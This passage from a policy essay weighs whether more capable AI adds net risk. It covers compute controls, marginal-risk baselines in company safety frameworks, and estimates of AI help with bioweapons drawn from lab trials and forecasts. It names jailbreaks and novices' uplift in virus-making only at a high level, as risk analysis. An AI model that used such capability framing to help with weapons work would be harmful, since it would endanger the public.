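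These chip controls fit the five criteria less well than the verification proposals do. Keeping chips from Chinese companies prevents their use there for hospital software as well as for dangerous experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the first two criteria. American companies would also lose sales. The Institute for Progress replies that chips are scarce, so every chip sold to China is one fewer for American users. That reply helps the controls meet the second criterion if one counts only the spread of AI in America. Whether the controls are low-regret then depends on how much one values an American lead and whether American companies would use the extra months for safety.

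Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the plan, that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides". They are especially worried that governments would regulate badly. If pacing did become necessary, they would first identify which automated research was too risky, then encourage companies to move chips and staff from it to safety research or to products based on existing models. They also want a plan ready because frightened politicians without one might do something worse, such as banning new data centres. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, likewise values the proposals for giving countries more options.

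### What small duties cost, and whether they stay small

The best-documented compliance costs are for the reporting rule proposed in 2024. The Commerce Department expected it to apply to at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* that industry groups called this a serious underestimate. He asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the first-year hours, and got 280, 380 and 1,140. At $100.61 an hour, the rate that economists working for California used for lawyers, 333 hours would cost about $33,500 and 1,140 hours about $115,000.

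The highest estimate that Rinehart reports, $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year, comes from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, so it deserves little weight. But even $815,500 is about 1.2% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for the computing cost of one run at 10^26 operations. If all 15 companies paid that much, the total would be about $12 million a year. California's economists expected the state's new rules on automated decisions, which cover thousands of ordinary businesses, to cost about $835 million in their first year. Rules that cover only a few companies cost far less in total, which is a good argument for the filter.

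None of these figures is reliable. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed federal paperwork estimates in 2018, it found one that was too low by as much as $270 million. The estimates for the reporting rule also leave out the cost of running the safety tests or securing the models. Casper and colleagues point out that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, which reduces both the burden and the safety that the rule would add. The rule's main benefit is that companies could no longer choose which results to reveal.

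A more serious worry is that small duties will grow. New York's law resembles California's but goes further in several ways, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). It requires developers to register and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million, against $1 million per violation in California. New York's regulators can also write further rules. The comparison shows how easily one legislature can add to the duties another has set, though not that any single law has expanded.

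Casper and colleagues reply that reporting will lead to stricter rules only if the reports persuade people that such rules are necessary. This is too optimistic, because a register of chips and developers also makes a badly justified restriction easier to impose, and a government might use it after a frightening incident without reading the reports. Fist and Khan include their fifth criterion for this reason. A law could reduce the danger by expiring after a few years unless lawmakers renewed it, and by requiring test evidence before a regulator could restrict a model.

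These arguments give much less support to a compute cap. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, and a cap is a substantive rule. Heim and Koessler oppose using compute to decide what happens to a model, which is what a cap does. A supporter might fairly answer that a cap preserves the most important option, because humanity can build a system later but can't undo its own extinction. If the loss in the table above were $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the $40 billion limit on training would break even at a probability of only 0.8%. But the decision would then depend on whether the probability of such a disaster is above 0.8% and whether the limit would work half the time. Both questions need evidence, so uncertainty alone can't justify a cap.

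The four views can now be set against the five links between "more capable AI is more dangerous" and "so limit compute":

| Link | Capability adds risk, so limit compute | Capability reduces risk or leaves it unchanged | Compute is the wrong thing to regulate | Compute rules pay even if the risk is unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability adds net risk | Accepts | Denies | Can accept | Leaves open, but needs a real possibility |
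| Compute drives capability | Accepts | Mostly accepts; the overhang argument depends on it | Accepts only in part, and less each year | Accepts as a rough guide |
| The rule holds capability back | Accepts for a strict cap, if limits on research support it | Divided; the overhang argument says it does until the rule ends | Denies that it does for long | Doesn't need it for reporting |
| Rivals do not undo it | Accepts if a treaty binds them | Doubts | Doubts | Doesn't need it for domestic reporting; wants verification in case an agreement becomes necessary |
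| The gain exceeds the cost | Accepts | Denies for limits, but can accept reporting | Denies for rules that rest on compute alone | Accepts for reporting and verification, but not for a cap on present evidence |

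## Added risk compared with what

A model's added risk has to be measured against some alternative, and the choice of alternative can greatly change the answer. In an invented country where nothing but AI changes, fraudsters would take $100 million a year if nobody had AI, and $130 million with the models of 2023. Annual losses had reached $180 million when a developer released its previous model, and $198 million once a competitor was selling a stronger one. The developer now releases a model as strong as the competitor's, and losses rise to $200 million.

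| Baseline | Yearly losses in that situation | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| People working without AI | $100 million | $100 million |
| The AI of 2023 | $130 million | $70 million |
| The developer's previous model | $180 million | $20 million |
| A competitor's model | $198 million | $2 million |

Williams and colleagues set out these four baselines in their October 2025 brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). All four figures are correct. The first two measure how much AI progress has added to the country's risk, while the last measures only the change from this one release, so a developer that wanted to look safe would naturally report that one.

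Testers who use a human baseline usually compare how well a model and people do particular tasks. Someone still has to estimate how much harm the difference in performance causes.

Koessler and colleagues want developers to state added risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

### Six steps for one kind of misuse

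Kapoor and colleagues ask how much misuse open-weight models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. They divide the analysis into six steps. One of their examples is sexual images made by altering photographs of a person without consent.

1. *Identify the threat.* The culprits are usually individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram. They target public figures and people they know.
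2. *Establish the existing risk without open models.* People have long used Photoshop for this. Users of one Telegram bot, which ran on older machine-learning techniques, generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. *Establish the existing defences.* Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removal across platforms. But the software runs on ordinary computers and has already spread widely.
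4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Someone can adjust an open model to produce images of a specific person, and other people can then use it without any skill in editing photographs. Developers of closed models can block such requests, whereas users of open models can easily get round the safeguards. There had already been several real cases.
5. *Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk.* Some of these models run on a phone, so preventing their spread is generally not feasible. Platforms can still act against models tailored to this purpose and against the images themselves. New laws may achieve less, because people can share the images anonymously or through encrypted channels.
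6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here, but that using them to find software flaws automatically did not do so. Defenders had used similar tools for years, and nobody had shown that attackers were succeeding with open models. This second conclusion, from February 2024, assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

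Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but not how much of that information was already on the internet. The researchers said an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. By itself, though, it doesn't show whether open models add risk.

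The six steps can't settle whether a developer should release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework has no way to weigh benefits against marginal risk and ignores what society loses if a developer withholds a model. The framework also covers only known kinds of misuse, and they set aside scenarios in which AI takes over. The fifth step counts defences against the misuse being assessed, which brings the result closer to net risk, but the framework leaves out a model's help in preventing other harms.

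### Competitor clauses

Most large AI companies publish a safety framework, which describes the capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published one. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these organisations explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors' models.

Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because the added risk would be "small". It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Its first policy, from 2023, was much narrower. It allowed loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with the government.

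OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, with more conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, it would have to rigorously confirm that a competitor had released or developed such a model without comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. That last condition is valuable because it would stop two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, since they can't both have the stronger safeguards. But one careless developer could still lead every careful company to lower its safeguards to just above that developer's level.

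Google DeepMind could relax its security for a model if public models with weaker security were at least as capable. Microsoft and Amazon measured how much a model helps beyond what is already available, and Microsoft explicitly included open-weight models in that comparison.

The company's test was the most permissive on this point. A model reached Meta's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, neither of two equally dangerous models on the market would meet that test, since the catastrophe could happen with the other.

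Researchers disagree about when Google DeepMind's clause first appeared. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, date it to the September 2025 version of the company's framework and say the February version had no such clause. Williams and colleagues seem to be right that it is older, because they quote a passage from the February version that makes the company's adoption of its protocols depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

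Companies have since revised these documents, so the count of six may be out of date. Stelling and colleagues report that version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed its unilateral pause commitments. Those commitments applied whatever competitors did, so removing them, like including a competitor clause, gives the company more freedom to base its decisions on what competitors do. Anthropic did explain its reasons at length.

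Other changes were harder to notice. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes that developers don't disclose, describes a framework that had required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute. The developer replaced this requirement with risk reports every three to six months and announced the new schedule without mentioning that the old trigger was gone. xAI's later framework is an example that points away from competitor baselines. Its test is whether each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable with a margin of security. This is closer to a limit on absolute risk, though its value depends on what xAI considers acceptable.

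### Whether matching a careless competitor adds nothing

The argument for a competitor clause is that if a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, a second company achieves little by refusing. But the second company adds no risk by lowering its safeguards only if several conditions hold.

A company that compares its model's risk with that of a competitor's model has to know what the other model can do and how well protected it is. Companies find this hard even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model had reached the level that required them. Competitors may also exaggerate their models' abilities in public and keep their safeguards secret. Companies can test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but the company making the comparison still saves money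 if it concludes that its competitor is careless.

The criminals also have to know about the competitor's model and be able to switch to it easily. Someone who already uses a famous model may never have heard of a slightly more dangerous one, or may lack the skill to run an open-weight model. Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable. They think it even less likely that a second model would give criminals no extra help, since each model may be good at a part of the task that the other does badly.

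Harm from accidents usually grows with the number of users. Suppose a competitor's chatbot has 10 million users and gives seriously harmful medical advice to one in 100,000 of them each year, or 100 people. A more careful company has 30 million users and harms one in a million, or 30 people. If it lowers its safeguards to the competitor's level, it will harm 300, and the total will rise from 130 to 400. The competitor's chatbot could have harmed those 270 extra people only if they had used it instead.

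Loss of control is harder to assess because the risks may combine. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^2 = 1.99%

so the second model nearly doubles the risk. It would add less if both developers used the same flawed technique, because the models would then tend to fail together. It could add more if escaped models exchanged code or made each other's behaviour worse, as Williams and colleagues fear.

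A competitor baseline is most misleading for very large risks. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines three developers. Each has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and the first one built has only a 10% chance of being safe. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 72%. A second raises it to 86.4%, and a third to about 89.3%.

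The third developer therefore adds only 2.9 percentage points. Because the developers are identical, each can truthfully say the same about itself. Their marginal risks add up to less than 9 points, while the world faces an 89% chance of catastrophe. So a company can calculate its marginal risk correctly and still be taking part in something whose total risk nobody should accept.

Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can say the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

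### How small increases accumulate

Comparing each model with the one before it creates another problem, even when every measurement is accurate. Suppose a regulator allows a new model to be up to 15% riskier than the last, and each release is 10% riskier. Every release passes. If the original risk was 100, the risk after *n* releases is 100 × 1.1^*n*:

| Release | Risk | Rise since the last release | Rise since the start |
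|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |

After eight releases the risk is about 2.1 times the original, even though every release complied with the rule. If the regulator had measured the same 15% limit from the starting point, the second release would have failed.

The figures are invented, and AI risk may not be rising if defences improve quickly enough. But a regulator who looked only at the third column could not tell whether it was. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly warns that when new models are compared with the most dangerous ones already available, each can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

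A developer could also get around the limit by taking smaller steps. A model 21% riskier than the last would exceed the limit, but the developer could first release one that was 10% riskier, wait a month, and then release the 21% model, which would be only 10% riskier than the one in between. More developers would speed this up. The LessWrong essay points out that ten companies each adding 1% a month would together raise risk by about 10% a month. Its author suggests that limiting how fast marginal risk may rise would make more sense than limiting each step, but hasn't seen anyone propose this.

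Some relative rules avoid the problem. Ziosi and colleagues mention a European transport principle called GAMAB, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Because the principle permits no increase, risk can't accumulate from one system to the next. The rule in the example fails because it permits an increase and then uses the higher level as the next baseline.

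### The case for a baseline that moves

A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. If a regulator always compared new models with the AI of 2023, a model that only matched what anyone could already download would look as dangerous as the first model to offer the same capabilities. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that fixed standards could handicap a developer whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards, while standards that move could allow gradual "risk creep".

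Open-weight models provide the best argument for moving the baseline. Suppose a safeguard on a closed model prevents $10 million of harm a year but costs honest users $2 million by refusing some of their legitimate requests, so it is clearly worth having. Then another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model, and 95% of the criminals whom the safeguard would have stopped download that instead. The safeguard now prevents only $500,000 of harm a year and is no longer worth its cost. It would still be worth its cost if fewer than 80% switched, so the decision depends on how many actually do.

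The argument for comparing a model with open models is even stronger when the question is how well to protect it against theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model if he can download a similar one. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let developers use open models as a baseline for security, but doesn't make clear whether they may do the same for safety.

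*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would apply this reasoning to open-weight models themselves. A model more capable than the best closed models would get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One about as capable would get standard evaluations, and one well below that level would need only simplified checks. This would direct effort to the releases that change the most. But like Hooker's adjustable threshold, it would relax the checks on older models whose abilities hadn't changed, which is reasonable only if people can already get the same abilities elsewhere. Criminals can't yet get an ability that only closed models have, behind good safeguards. Open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier, so their developers will often be deciding whether to make such an ability available for the first time.

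The baseline should also leave out models that competitors are only expected to release. Suppose two companies each hold back a dangerous model. If each assumes the other will release its model, each can estimate its own marginal risk at nearly zero, and both may release models that neither would have released alone. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected systems could make every company reckless in this way.

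### Different baselines for developers and regulators

A developer deciding whether to release a model should compare the world with that release to the world without it. The baseline should include open-weight models that people can already download, because nobody can take them back. A competitor's closed model should count for much less, since the competitor can still improve its safeguards or withdraw it. Models that competitors might release later should not count at all. The developer should also publish a comparison with the risk at a fixed earlier date, so that outsiders can see whether small increases have added up to a large one.

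A regulator judging the whole trend needs the fixed date and should add up the risk from all developers. A company can say that its competitors would have caused the harm anyway, but a regulator has authority over the competitors too. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers. (Foreign developers are a real exception, because a regulator may have no authority over them.)

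A fixed baseline becomes harder to use over time. By 2030, nobody will know exactly how much fraud there would have been with only the AI of 2023, because banks, criminals and the police will all have changed what they do. This is a good reason to add a limit on absolute risk, which doesn't require a baseline. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable, as Ziosi and colleagues report. Estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that a regulator would need a wide margin for error, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

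The claim that the next step in frontier capability adds net risk is about the whole trend, so it should be measured against the regulator's baseline. Experiments that compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet are more useful here than comparisons with competitors' models, because the internet-only baseline stays the same when a new model comes out.

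## Biological weapons: from test results to expected deaths

Researchers who study biological weapons have tested what AI models know, compared how novices do in a laboratory with and without the models' help, and asked experts what the results mean for the risk of an epidemic. The models look much more dangerous in the written tests than in the laboratory.

The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the best-known written tests, has 322 questions about what went wrong in difficult experiments. Leading experts who took portions of it averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. Such scores have helped persuade developers to add safeguards, but they don't measure how many people are likely to die.

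### The steps between a score and an outbreak

A deliberate epidemic requires at least six things:

1. *Knowledge.* Somebody learns what could cause an epidemic and, in principle, how to make it.
2. *Laboratory skill.* They can do delicate work by hand and notice when it has failed.
3. *Materials.* They get equipment and supplies without a supplier or the police stopping them.
4. *Intent.* They want to kill indiscriminately, and still want to after months of work.
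5. *Release.* What they release infects people and spreads.
6. *Response.* Doctors and governments fail to contain it.

A written test mostly measures knowledge. An attacker has to get through every step, so the effect of a model's help with a step depends on how hard that step is without the model. Suppose 80% of would-be attackers can already find the knowledge they need, but only 2% have the skill. If knowledge and skill are independent, a model that supplies all the missing knowledge makes success 1.25 times as likely, while one that raises the share with enough skill to 4% doubles the chance of success.

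The risk of a biological attack also depends on intent. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare, so most people who could carry one out don't want to. This is less reassuring if AI gives the same skills to a group a hundred times larger, because even if very few people want to carry out an attack, at least one of them will then be able to.

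### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

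All participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that models made people worse at the tasks.

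People with models did better at some parts of the work. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (It would be wrong to multiply 1.42 by itself for a sequence of three tasks. The same statistical model gives 1.32 for completing all three core tasks.)

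The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of people would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. The success rate they observed was much lower. At that rate, they calculate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17.4%. So the trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn large numbers of novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out that they nearly doubled the small number who succeed.

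One reason for the weak result is that novices couldn't tell good advice from bad. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone do delicate work may be a better way to learn it than reading about it.

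The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. But a determined attacker might have more than eight weeks, start with more training, or learn to use the models better than the participants did after a four-hour course. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

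Models help novices much more when the whole task is on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, above the experts' average but far below what the models scored alone. The novices had access to better answers than they gave, which fits what Hong and colleagues saw in the laboratory.

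The main weakness of this evidence is its age. The 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues tested models that are now more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and still relies on the 2025 trial. That trial is a large improvement on earlier studies in this field, which *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), another review, described as often speculative or methodologically immature.

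### What forecasters expected

Nobody can directly observe the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, so some researchers ask people to estimate it. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters, who estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

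The experts then considered what would happen if AI acquired particular abilities. If a model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median estimate rose to 1.5%. The rise in expected deaths is at least

(0.015 − 0.003) × 100,000 = 1,200 a year

This is a minimum because 100,000 deaths is the smallest epidemic that counts. If the average epidemic killed 2.5 million people, the same rise in probability would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year.

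The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. In a separate scenario in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza virus, and the median estimate of the risk is 1.25%. It falls to 0.4% if AI companies guard against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) and the law requires synthetic DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two measures remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

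The median respondent thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. But *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that a model had already done so, and the institute identifies it as OpenAI's o3. So the experts' answers, taken literally, imply that the risk had already risen fivefold.

A second survey makes that hard to believe. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they came out. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

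The same people also estimated the chance that humans would cause a large outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. Their median estimate was 0.3%, even though a model had already matched the virologists and this survey also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but caused $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the results of the trial, their median fell to 0.2%.

The two surveys asked different people slightly different questions, and respondents to the second may have expected safeguards to be in place by 2028. Still, the most likely explanation is that the experts in the first survey overestimated what a high test score would mean in practice. The trial suggests that a model can beat virologists at answering questions without making a novice as capable as a virologist. Treating the 1,200 deaths as a measurement of present risk would therefore be misleading.

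According to the second survey's median estimate, the risk of an outbreak would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded with models. So a tenfold rise in the success rate, from 5% to 50%, would raise the risk only about fourfold, which makes sense if most people who gain the skill don't want to use it.

### Righetti's model

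In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a GovAI researcher who also worked on the laboratory trial, turns these considerations into a calculation. He looks only at attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people who aren't acting for a state or terrorist organisation. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people.

The calculation has six inputs. Four of them differ between groups of people, and an arrow shows how he thinks a much more helpful AI would change them:

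| Input | Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | Science and engineering graduates | Others with the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would avoid being caught or stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million such people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

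The other two inputs are a 20% chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and an average of 2.5 million deaths if it does.

For biology PhDs without the more helpful AI, the expected number of attacks in a year is

150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.006

Adding the other two groups gives about 0.008 attacks a year, or one every 120 years. With a 20% chance that each becomes an epidemic, the yearly risk is about 0.16%. The same calculation with the higher figures gives about 1.1%. Righetti's simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every input, give 0.15% and 1.05%.

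He estimates that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Multiplying the inputs in the table would give roughly twice as many, because he reports the median of his simulations, and a few enormous simulated epidemics pull the average above it. Expected harm arguably depends on the average, so 14,000 may be too low even if all his assumptions are right.

In this model, AI increases the number of capable people about elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are much less likely to attempt an attack than biology PhDs are. The risk rises much faster if AI also makes attempts more attractive. If only the graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their rate of attempts rises, to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

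The rate of attempts is also the weakest input. Past cases of people seeking such weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year, while a comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents suggests about 0.1. Public records may leave out many foiled or abandoned plots. Some experts told Righetti that the true number of people trying to use the poison ricin in the United States was more than 30 times the official figure.

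Righetti estimates the yearly risk with the more helpful AI at between 0.15% and about 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work gave a median of 0.6%, up from 0.1% without that AI, and 8,000 expected deaths a year. Their agreement only modestly supports his estimates, because they had read a draft with his figures before giving their own.

Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths also assumes that a trial has shown that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus from start to finish within three months, and that AI can help them write a satisfactory plan of attack. The novices in the 2025 trial had easier, separate tasks, and those with models did slightly worse than those without. Unless later models help novices much more, the world hasn't reached his scenario.

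### What developers report

AI companies add safeguards on weaker evidence than Righetti requires for his scenario. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. That uncertainty is a good reason to take precautions with little downside, but it is much weaker than a finding that novices can now develop these weapons.

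The system cards that companies publish with new models give some more direct evidence. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial in which 33 biologists with PhD-level training drew up plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, but no plan was fully viable. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.5 shows that an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 43.8% on questions about correcting laboratory protocols, below the experts' 54%.

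Anthropic's result for experts is more worrying than anything in the novice trial. Biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the attacks in Righetti's model before AI improves, because they already have much of the skill and he thinks they are more likely to try. If AI doubled their success in the laboratory and helped nobody else, the yearly risk would rise from 0.16% to about 0.28% on his inputs. This rise is smaller than in his main scenario, but it wouldn't require AI to teach novices delicate manual work.

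A better plan on paper may not lead to better work in the laboratory, and nobody seems to have run a laboratory trial with experts. Developers also test their own products against thresholds they set themselves. An independent repeat of the 2025 trial, with current models and some trained biologists among the participants, would be far more informative than another written test.

### Defence and medicine

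The measures most likely to reduce the risk are fairly well known, but governments haven't made them universal. Harvard's Belfer Center reports that the safeguards on American frontier models are mostly voluntary, that DNA screening isn't mandatory across the whole private market, and that outbreak detection is too slow to get ahead of a threat. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. The 0.4% estimate is therefore for a world with better safeguards than this one.

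AI could also strengthen defences directly, for example by helping scientists develop vaccines. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Nobody has yet measured how much this investment reduces the risk.

The evidence on medicine is mostly about specialised systems. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* describes one from Imperial College London that looks for heart disease in routine recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers tested it on recordings from roughly 67,000 patients, and it could help doctors decide whom to examine first. In another project, scientists used AI to design viruses that kill bacteria. Of 285 designs, 16 worked, though nobody has shown that they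 are safe or effective treatments. These are real advances, but they didn't come from better chatbots, so they shouldn't count in favour of building more capable general-purpose models.

General-purpose models have more modest results so far. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and the company Ginkgo Bioworks cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40%. People chose the problem, set the limits of the experiments and improved some of the ingredients, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the model. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had led the discovery of a possible new gene-editing mechanism. Outside experts told Scripps News that the result was preliminary (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*), and a researcher in Copenhagen says he had already found essentially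 the same thing.

A small improvement in medicine could outweigh the deaths estimated above. About 60 million people die each year, and the 12,000 extra deaths in Righetti's scenario equal about one in 5,000 of those. If general-purpose AI sped up medical research enough to prevent that share of deaths, it would offset the extra ones. That seems achievable over a decade or two, but it hasn't happened yet, and a single very large epidemic could kill more people than many years of such progress would save.

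### The net effect

For biological harm alone, the next advance in frontier models probably adds net risk. An attacker needs only one capable model without working safeguards, whereas defenders need laws, laboratories and health services that a better model can't provide by itself. The models of mid-2025 seem to have added little for novices. For later models, the forecasts suggest that the yearly chance of a large epidemic rises by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending mostly on safeguards and on how much laboratory skill the models can teach. The low end corresponds to at least 100 expected deaths a year, and the high end to at least 1,200 and perhaps tens of thousands. These numbers are guesses by informed people, and the laboratory evidence favours the lower half of the range.

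If medical benefits count as harm prevented, it is uncertain whether more capable AI models add to net risk or reduce it. Someone who expects AI to speed up medicine substantially can reasonably conclude that these models reduce it.

These findings only weakly support regulating compute. Forecasters thought that controlling who can use a model and who can buy DNA would remove most of the added risk, and neither safeguard depends on how much compute went into training. A regulator could still use a compute threshold to decide which general-purpose models to test for biological risk. This would work less well for specialised biology models, since a relatively small one trained on the right genetic data can already design working viruses that infect bacteria. Righetti compares the appropriate response to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

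## Cyberattacks: whether attackers or defenders gain more

A more capable AI model can supply much of what a software company needs to protect its products, but it can't supply the laboratories and hospitals that contain an epidemic. The company looks for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let someone do things its makers never intended, so that it can repair them. Criminals look for the same mistakes in order to use them. A model that finds vulnerabilities faster could help either side, so its effect on net risk depends on which side it helps more.

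Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that open models hadn't added to the risk of cyberattacks, but they assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have since become much better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so that assumption needs re-examining.

### How the balance changes as both sides improve

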